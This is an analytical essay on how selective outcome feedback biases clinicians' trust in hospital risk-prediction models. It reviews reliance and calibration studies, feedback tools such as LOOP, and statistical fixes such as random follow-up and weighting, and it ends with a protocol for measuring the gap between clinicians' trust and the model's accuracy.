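When people don't see outcomes, they can still compare the model's answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether they do, using the same kind of speed-dating predictions as Yin and colleagues' stated-accuracy experiments. Their first experiment had 301 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first 20 tasks were ones people tend to feel sure about, and each participant saw one of three models. All three models were right 70% of the time, but they agreed with participants' own first answers in about 45%, 67% or 90% of cases. Participants were not told which answers were right.

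Participants who had experienced more agreement guessed that their model was more accurate. Since all three models were equally accurate, at least two of the groups must have been wrong on average. In ten further tasks, on which the three models gave identical advice, participants who had seen high agreement followed the advice more than those who had seen low agreement, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

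Agreement does carry some information about accuracy. If a clinician is right with probability q, the model is right with probability p, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If their errors were independent, a clinician who is right 90% of the time would agree with an 87% accurate model in about 80% of cases. One who is right 70% of the time would agree with it in only 65%, and might conclude that the model was poor. But the errors are rarely independent. A model trained on doctors' records may make the same mistakes as doctors, who would then count its worst mistakes in its favour. The radiologists who said they trusted a brain-bleed detector when it matched their own reading may have been using agreement as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

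In a second experiment with 466 participants, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 tasks that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, reliance depended on the revealed accuracy, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a detectable effect. The figure in that experiment was correct, but if a hospital reported accuracy only for cases with visible outcomes, its staff could stop judging the model by agreement and start judging it by a misleading figure.

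Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) come closer to the situation on a ward in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* by using a risk model and varying whether people saw outcomes. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years, then saw the model's estimated probability and could revise their answer. The experimenters arranged for the model's prediction to match a participant's first answer in nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. Only some participants then learned whether each defendant had been re-arrested.

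Earlier agreement barely changed how often the 493 participants followed the model in 15 later cases without feedback. It did make them more confident in their predictions, but only if they had received no outcome feedback.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the weaker effect. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases that people found hard. Participants got only 45% of these right, and a model's agreement means little to somebody who is guessing. The researchers also told participants that the model was well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it. They excluded 369 of 862 recruits for failing attention checks, so the sample may have been unusually careful. For a clinician, agreement probably affects trust most in cases she feels sure about, which are also those where she is least likely to check what happened.

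### Learning where the model fails

Uneven feedback can also mislead clinicians about which patients the model gets wrong. In the assembly-line game, Bansal and colleagues found that people did better when the AI's errors followed one simple rule, such as failing on all red squares, than when they followed two. People also generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider.

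The worker who at first distrusted only small red circles widened her rule because the game showed her each mistake. A doctor who has noticed that a model fails for young patients with low blood pressure can't widen that rule in the same way if the older patients it fails for end up in another hospital, where the doctor doesn't see their outcomes.

Uneven feedback can even suggest a difference in accuracy where none exists. Suppose half of the clinic's 850 unflagged patients live nearby and half live far away, and the model misses 20 events in each half. If staff hear about every nearby miss and no distant one, the model will appear 95.3% accurate for nearby patients and 100% accurate for distant ones. A careful clinician would reasonably learn to double-check the model for nearby patients, and distant patients would get less attention although their risk was the same.

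### Partial feedback and overconfidence

*Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues, 2019) compared partial with complete feedback in a small experiment outside medicine. The 18 participants repeatedly chose between pairs of symbols that won or lost money with different probabilities. They saw either the result of only the symbol they chose (partial feedback) or the results of both symbols (complete feedback). They also stated the probability that each choice was correct, and a payment rule rewarded honest answers.

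| | Partial feedback | Complete feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when choosing between gains | 14.0 points | 2.5 points |

When people chose between losses, overconfidence was only 1.6 points even with partial feedback, so partial feedback doesn't produce overconfidence by itself. Clinical risk prediction is mostly about avoiding harm and may resemble the loss condition more than the gain condition. Performance also differed between partial and complete feedback, so the smaller gap between confidence and performance needn't mean people became less confident.

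The experiment measured people's confidence in their own choices rather than their trust in an AI. But as in clinical work, what people found out depended on what they chose.

### When trust decides what comes back

So far, s₁ and s₀ have been fixed, but trust can change them. An emergency doctor who is unsure about the model's non-flags might phone half of the unflagged patients the next day and learn of half the missed events among patients who had not come back. Once she trusts the model, she stops calling, hears about fewer misses and trusts it more. If she distrusts flags and stops investigating them, she also stops finding the cases where they were right.

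Biswas (2026) simulated a loop of this kind in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. In the simulation, 400 users repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or accept it after checking. Checking shows them how good the answer was, while accepting without checking gives a weaker and more favorable signal. With a poor AI, final trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.534 when users did not observe the AI's quality and 0.497 when they learned about it by checking.

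That difference is modest, and its direction follows from the assumption that unchecked answers look better than they are. The simulation is more informative about how users influence each other. When users could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and this made doing so more attractive, the share who checked fell from 29% to 0.4%, so few received accurate feedback. On a ward, one nurse who stops following up unflagged patients loses some information, but if the whole shift does the same, nobody will notice which patients the AI missed.

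A mathematical treatment of learning with an AI shows how much depends on complete feedback. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study a person who combines her own confidence with the AI's and has to discover, case by case, when to act. Their measure is regret, the total benefit she loses compared with somebody who knew the best policy from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, they prove that in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to

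√(H × B × T)

Learning is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that the event never becomes less likely as either the person's or the AI's confidence in it rises. The person then needs to find only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of her own. With 4 levels of human confidence and 10 of AI confidence, she has to learn 4 cut-offs instead of 40 separate combinations. Regret grows no faster than √(H × T × log T), which no longer depends on B.

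In both formulas, the total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision can shrink towards zero. This is possible because the person learns the true outcome whatever she decides. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who starts antibiotics before a culture result is back. The result arrives either way, so she can work out whether waiting would have been better. They contrast this with treatments whose benefit is known only if the patient receives them. The lower limit on regret carries over easily to that case, but they leave open how much alignment would still help.

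Learners who get only partial feedback can sometimes act to get more, as the recruiters in *Living and Learning* did when they hired more people. Clinicians have less freedom to do this, because scanning an unflagged patient only to check the model exposes that patient to radiation to benefit later patients.

None of these studies varied which outcomes clinicians learned while they worked with a risk model. The drift in clinicians' estimates is an inference from the arithmetic, experiments with lay people, and evidence that hospital clinicians learn some outcomes more often than others. I find the arithmetic hard to dispute, but we don't know how closely clinicians follow it, because that depends on what they assume about the patients they never hear about.

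An experiment modeled on *What you see* could settle much of this. In that study, one group of participants sees only some of the signals, while a control group receives the same information with every signal on the screen. Researchers could show nurses a series of past patients whom a model had not flagged, and reveal all the outcomes to one group. A second group would see every miss and 5% of the other outcomes, as in the emergency department. If the second group estimates the model's accuracy at about 50%, they are ignoring the patients whose outcomes they didn't see. If they estimate about 95%, they are assuming that those patients stayed well. The clinic's pattern of feedback couldn't distinguish the two, because nurses would say 99.5% in either case.

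## Correcting the estimate and the measurement

Because of uneven feedback, clinicians form wrong beliefs about the model, and the hospital may compare those beliefs with a wrong accuracy figure. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. For example, a hospital that sent its clinicians every outcome would still misjudge their improved beliefs if it calculated the model's accuracy only from the patients who came back.

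### Feedback on a clinician's own diagnoses

Two randomized trials gave trainee doctors feedback on their diagnoses. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 Dutch medical interns to diagnose 20 chest X-rays. After each X-ray, some interns got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it. The 116 interns who completed the study then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

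| Earlier feedback | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 points | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 point | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 points | 0.19 |

Staal and colleagues measured calibration by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that goes with variation in confidence. R² ignores the overall level of confidence, so a group that was always 30 percentage points too confident could still score a perfect 1. The explanation group had the highest R², but the group that learned only whether they were right had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy. If each data point is one intern, each group had only about 40 data points, and even the difference between R² values of 0.05 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance.

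Feedback also taught the interns to read X-rays, so Staal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the interns had become better judges of their own accuracy or just more accurate. On difficult X-rays, R² was no higher than 0.02 in any group, though the test included only two of these.

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), 69 general-practice residents diagnosed harder cases, with an average accuracy of 42%. About half saw the correct diagnosis after each of 12 written cases, but this did not improve their calibration. The average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy was 46 points with feedback and 42 without (P = .20), and the signed gap was +15 points with feedback and +22 without (P = .18).

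Even on correct diagnoses, the residents who got feedback were underconfident by 35 points, compared with 25 points in the control group, although Kuhn and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data. On a nine-point scale, residents with feedback were 0.8 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, compared with 1.2 points for residents without feedback. Seeing their mistakes may have made residents more cautious without helping them recognize which diagnoses were wrong.

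Clinicians could easily react to a model in the same way. In the running example, six in ten flags are false alarms, and a nurse who learns of every false alarm may lose confidence in all flags, including those with very high scores, which are usually right. The interns' result is harder to apply, because part of their improvement came from getting better at the task, and feedback to staff doesn't make a risk model more accurate. A trial that kept the model and its patients the same would be easier to interpret, because any reduction in the trust gap would have to come from a change in the clinicians' beliefs.

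### Feedback on an AI's predictions

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, directly tested the effect of feedback about an AI's predictions on 1,511 lay participants. The participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Randomly selected participants learned the outcome after each revised estimate.

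Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's answer. Someone who goes from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's answer of 60% has moved halfway. Feedback increased this movement, while explanations of the AI had no robust effect on it, and neither made people's answers much more accurate. Feedback led some people to overshoot the AI's answer and others to move away from it. People trusted the AI less in later tasks if they had followed it and then found that their own first answer was better. The study measured only reliance, so it can't show whether feedback improved people's estimates of the AI's accuracy.

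Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found more hopeful results. They compared how well each human–AI combination performed with how well the human or the AI performed alone, whichever was better. The results are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

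| Conditions | Number of results | Advantage of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Outcome feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Only the negative result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Their paper first appeared in December 2025. In the more cautious August 2026 version, they describe the evidence for feedback as tentative and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

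Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none of them randomly assigned people to receive it. Studies with feedback may also have used different tasks or better AIs. Adding the other study characteristics one at a time didn't change the direction of the effects, but that can't rule out unrecorded differences. The experiments by Ahn and colleagues did randomize feedback, so they are stronger evidence on whether it improves performance. They found little improvement, but their participants had only a dozen tasks in which to learn.

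Clinicians may also need feedback on their own accuracy to use a model well. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, had people judge the direction of moving dots with help from an algorithm they knew to be 70% accurate. On their own, people were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and 52% on hard ones. They ignored the algorithm on easy displays and relied on it for hard ones. A hospital could show doctors their own record beside the model's for the same kind of patient.

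### Sending outcomes back to clinicians

Linking Outcomes Of Patients (LOOP) is software that Strauss and colleagues developed with emergency clinicians at Johns Hopkins. It uses daily extracts of hospital records to show each clinician which of their patients died in hospital, needed a higher level of care within 24 hours of leaving the emergency department, or returned within 72 hours of discharge. It also lists every patient the clinician has seen, so the clinician can compare the number of bad outcomes with the total.

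Twelve clinicians tried LOOP in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. They first estimated how often their patients had each of three outcomes, using any lists they already kept. They underestimated deaths and overestimated transfers to a higher level of care, yet nine of the 12 had agreed that the information they gathered themselves was representative of all their patients. They had been spending a median of 1.5 hours a week following patients up. With LOOP, they found all three outcomes for the past 30 days in a median of about one minute.

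In their evaluation, Strauss and colleagues tested whether clinicians could use the software and liked it, but not whether it improved their practice or whether they kept using it. In a later pilot, described in *From Outcomes to Insights*, Lorenz, Ritter and colleagues asked six residents to write reflections on their LOOP data over a year. Many said they had changed their practice, for example in how they prescribed antibiotics, but the pilot had no comparison group.

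Other hospitals have measured whether outcome reports lead doctors to reopen patients' charts. In *Effect of an Outcome Feedback Reporting System*, emergency physicians received reports on children they had sent to intensive care. They reopened the charts of 26% of these children before the reports began and 80% afterwards. *Impact of an automated patient outcome feedback system* (2024) tested fortnightly emails that gave residents links to lists of their patients. The share of handoffs after which residents reopened the chart didn't jump when the emails began, but its monthly trend rose by 0.13 percentage points. A report about one very sick child may be harder to ignore than a list, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

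None of these systems was built to correct beliefs about a risk model. To do that, the reports would need to show the model's prediction beside each outcome and include patients who stayed well, both flagged and unflagged. LOOP's three outcomes are all adverse. It also draws on one health system's records, so it would probably miss a patient who went to an unconnected hospital.

Sending each clinician a few randomly chosen outcomes would give a fairer picture on average, but not every clinician would get one. If a clinician receives the outcomes of ten random unflagged patients, there is a 62% chance that none had a missed event (0.953¹⁰). The hospital should therefore also give everyone the combined result for the department.

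### Following up a random sample

Many hospitals will have to produce that combined result themselves. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after deployment.

For unflagged patients, the most direct method is to choose some at random and find out what happened to them, by phoning them and checking other hospitals' records. Staff must not choose the patients, because they would tend to choose the ones who worry them. The number needed is

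n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected accuracy, d is the margin of error and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For an NPV of 95.3% and a margin of 2 points, this is

1.96² × 0.953 × 0.047 / 0.02² ≈ 430 patients

| Figure to estimate | Margin of error | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| NPV of 95.3% | 2 points | 430 |
| NPV of 95.3% | 1 point | 1,720 |
| PPV of 40% | 5 points | 370 |
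| PPV of 40% | 2 points | 2,300 |

These numbers apply when the hospital draws its sample from a much larger group. Estimating PPV to the same margin of error as NPV takes more patients because PPV is closer to 50%, and percentages near 50% vary more from sample to sample.

A 2-point margin is imprecise for a risk this low, because it puts an unflagged patient's risk anywhere between 2.7% and 6.7%. But it would be enough to correct the estimate at the day-surgery clinic, where visible cases suggest a risk of 0.5%. A sample of 430 should contain about 20 missed events, compared with about two if the risk were 0.5%.

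The sample stops being random if staff can't reach some of the patients. Suppose they reach 387 of the 430 and find 12 events. If none of the other 43 patients had an event, the NPV is 97.2%. If all of them did, it is 87.2%. The true NPV is probably well inside this range, but the sample alone isn't enough to tell where. Staff would do better to keep trying to reach the 43 missing patients than to phone another 43 from the list.

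Software can collect some of the outcomes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging AI's predictions. People review the disagreements. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong. If the software wrongly found an event in 2% of the 410 patients who stayed well, it would add about eight false events to the 20 real ones. The software also can't extract a diagnosis for a patient who never had a scan.

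### Weighting the outcomes that are known

If a random sample is too expensive, a hospital can try to correct for bias in the outcomes it already has. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on verification bias, the error that arises in diagnostic testing when only selected patients receive the definitive test.

Inverse-probability weighting counts each known outcome more heavily the less likely the hospital was to learn it. Suppose 250 of the 850 unflagged patients are older and 600 are younger, and 30 of the older patients and 10 of the younger ones have a missed event. The hospital follows up 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones. Each followed-up older patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and each followed-up younger patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5.

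| | Patients followed up | Events found | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 200 | 24 | 1.25 | 250 | 30 |
| Younger | 120 | 2 | 5 | 600 | 10 |
| Total | 320 | 26 | | 850 | 40 |

Without weights, 294 of the 320 non-flags are correct, an NPV of 91.9%. With weights, it is 810 out of 850, the true 95.3%.

Weighting makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. If staff happened to find a third event among the younger patients, the estimated total would rise by five. If the hospital followed up no younger patients, it would have no outcomes from that group to weight.

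The method also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of follow-up doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose the hospital still learns the outcomes of 120 younger patients, but these include all ten who had an event, because those ten came back. The weight is still 5, so the ten events count as 50 and the estimated NPV is 90.6%. Adding more characteristics to the weights can help, but doctors also decide whom to test using bedside observations that may never be recorded. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes more complex methods for such cases. These methods require assumptions about how follow-up depends on unseen outcomes, so researchers should report how much the estimate changes with these assumptions.

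In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated five patterns of missing outcomes for a model whose accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value were all 75%.

| Outcomes more likely to be known | Apparent accuracy | Apparent PPV |
|---|---|---|
| No group (missing at random) | 75% | 75% |
| Cases that are hard to predict | 63% | 63% |
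| Cases that are easy to predict | 85% | 85% |
| Patients without the event | 75% | 61% |
| Patients with the event | 75% | 86% |

Weighting recovered the true figures in all five simulations, even when follow-up depended on the outcome. But Corbin and colleagues had set each patient's probability of follow-up themselves, so they knew the correct weights. A hospital has to estimate these probabilities, and weighting can fail if the estimates are wrong.

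Corbin and colleagues then used real records from Stanford to simulate three models that predicted the results of blood tests. An alert advised doctors not to order a test when its result was predictable. If doctors followed the advice, only the harder cases still had results, and the models' apparent AUC fell by up to 20%, which could have led a hospital to withdraw a tool that was working as intended.

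The hospital couldn't safely correct this by estimating how often doctors followed the alerts, because doctors' decisions probably depend on facts missing from the record. If doctors always complied, there would be no test results to weight. Corbin and colleagues proposed withholding a random 5% of alerts. When an alert is withheld, the doctor orders the test as usual, and its result gets a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20. The weighting recovered the models' true performance, although the estimate gets noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrinks.

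### Events that treatment prevented

Random follow-up and weighting correct for missing outcomes, but they can't correct for treatment that prevents an event, because no outcome is missing. In the earlier example, where early antibiotics halved the events among flagged patients, both methods would estimate a PPV of 20%, even though 40% of flagged patients would have had the event if staff hadn't acted on the flag.

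Experts can try to judge what would have happened to a patient under different treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies this approach to recovery after cardiac arrest. But no one can check those judgements, because the outcomes they describe were never observed.

A silent period, in which the model scores patients but staff don't see the results, gives more direct evidence. Because the flags can't change anyone's care, the hospital can measure how many flagged patients have the event under usual care. If it does this before launch, it doesn't have to take a working tool away from staff. The figure will become outdated if the patients, the model or usual care changes.

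After launch, a randomized comparison can measure both the model's accuracy and the effect of its flags. Suppose the hospital shows the flags for a random 75 of the 150 flagged patients and hides the rest. If acting on a flag halves the risk, about 30 patients in the hidden group will have the event, compared with about 15 in the shown group. The event rate in the hidden group, 40%, estimates the PPV, and the 20-point difference between the groups estimates the effect of showing the flag. With so few patients, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points.

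Hiding half of the flags would be hard to justify if staff already had good reason to think the flags helped patients. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical concerns can restrict such comparisons. Hiding only 5% would put fewer patients at risk at any one time, but the hospital would need 7,400 flags to collect the 370 hidden ones needed to estimate PPV to within 5 percentage points. A model that flags 15% of patients would have to score about 49,000 patients to produce that many flags.

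Hidden flags can also mislead staff. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. A nurse who sees no sepsis flag might watch the patient less closely than she would on a ward without the model. Patients whose flags were hidden would then have more events than under usual care, and both the PPV and the benefit of the flags would look too high. Introducing the model on some wards before others, in random order, avoids this problem because staff on the waiting wards don't expect flags.

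### A protocol for measuring the trust gap

Before launch, the hospital should run a silent period and use it to measure PPV and NPV at its own threshold. It should also choose its tolerance before it sees any of the clinicians' answers. It then asks each clinician two questions:

- "Of 100 patients the model flags, how many would have the event under usual care, if staff didn't see the flag?"
- "Of 100 patients the model doesn't flag, how many will have the event?"

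Subtracting the second answer from 100 gives the clinician's estimate of NPV. Without the condition in the first question, a nurse who has seen early treatment halve the number of events could correctly answer 20 and appear to undertrust the flags by 20 points. Asking for a likely range as well as a single number would show how certain the clinician is of each estimate.

The hospital should also record which outcomes each clinician could have seen. It can combine shift rosters, return visits, outcome reports and logs of who opened which chart. These sources leave out conversations between colleagues, but they allow a rough estimate of visible accuracy, v. The trust gap then has two parts:

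b − a = (b − v) + (v − a)

Suppose emergency doctors estimate the accuracy of non-flags at 60% on average, when it is 50.3% among the cases whose outcomes they see and 95.3% in the random sample. Their estimate is about 35 points too low overall. It is about 10 points above the accuracy in the cases they see, which is 45 points below the accuracy in the random sample. The cases they see could therefore explain an even larger error than the one they made, so the hospital should start by sending them the missing outcomes. If accuracy in those cases had been 95%, better follow-up would be unlikely to help, and the hospital would need to find out where the 60% came from.

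The hospital should run the survey at launch, again after perhaps three and six months, and after any change to the software or threshold. It should collect the answers before sharing the latest accuracy figures, or the survey will mainly test whether staff remember those figures. Answering the survey can change people's estimates, so the hospital could also survey a new group of staff each time and compare their answers with those of colleagues who have taken it before.

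Uncertainty in the gap comes from both sides of the subtraction. Suppose 40 nurses put NPV at 90% on average, and their answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of their average is 10 / √40 = 1.6 points, and that of an NPV from 430 patients is 1.0. The standard error of the gap is

√(1.6² + 1.0²) = 1.9 points

The gap is therefore −5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to −2. The nurses as a group probably underestimate the NPV, but with a tolerance of 5 points, the hospital can't yet say whether they count as undertrusting the model. It should also report how widely individual answers vary, since nurses' estimates can differ greatly even when their average is close to the NPV.

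### What the measurements cost

Follow-up takes the most work. If each of the 430 patients needs 20 minutes of phone calls and record checks, one round takes 143 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work for one person. Software reduces the work, but Lorenz and colleagues list cloud computing, licences and their research team's labour among the costs of LOOP. Some of their residents also found LOOP inconvenient to reach through the hospital's secure network.

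Privacy rules can also hinder outcome feedback. The *FPHC Wellbeing Charter*, written for clinicians who treat patients before they reach hospital, names limited resources and perceived problems with information governance as the main barriers to it. Hospitals need a legal basis for letting clinicians open the records of patients they no longer treat, and for contacting patients who thought their care had ended. LOOP limits the patient information that clinicians can see from outside the hospital.

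Staff also have privacy interests, since the protocol records what each nurse believes about the model and which charts she has opened. If managers could use these records to judge her performance, she might give the official accuracy figure instead of her own estimate. Keeping the survey separate from performance reviews and giving managers only group results would reduce the pressure to do so.

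Group results are also the only ones most hospitals could estimate with any precision. A doctor may see only 15 flagged patients in three months. The hospital can compare her stated confidence with the model's accuracy across all its patients, but 15 flags are too few to show whether the model is more or less accurate for her own patients.
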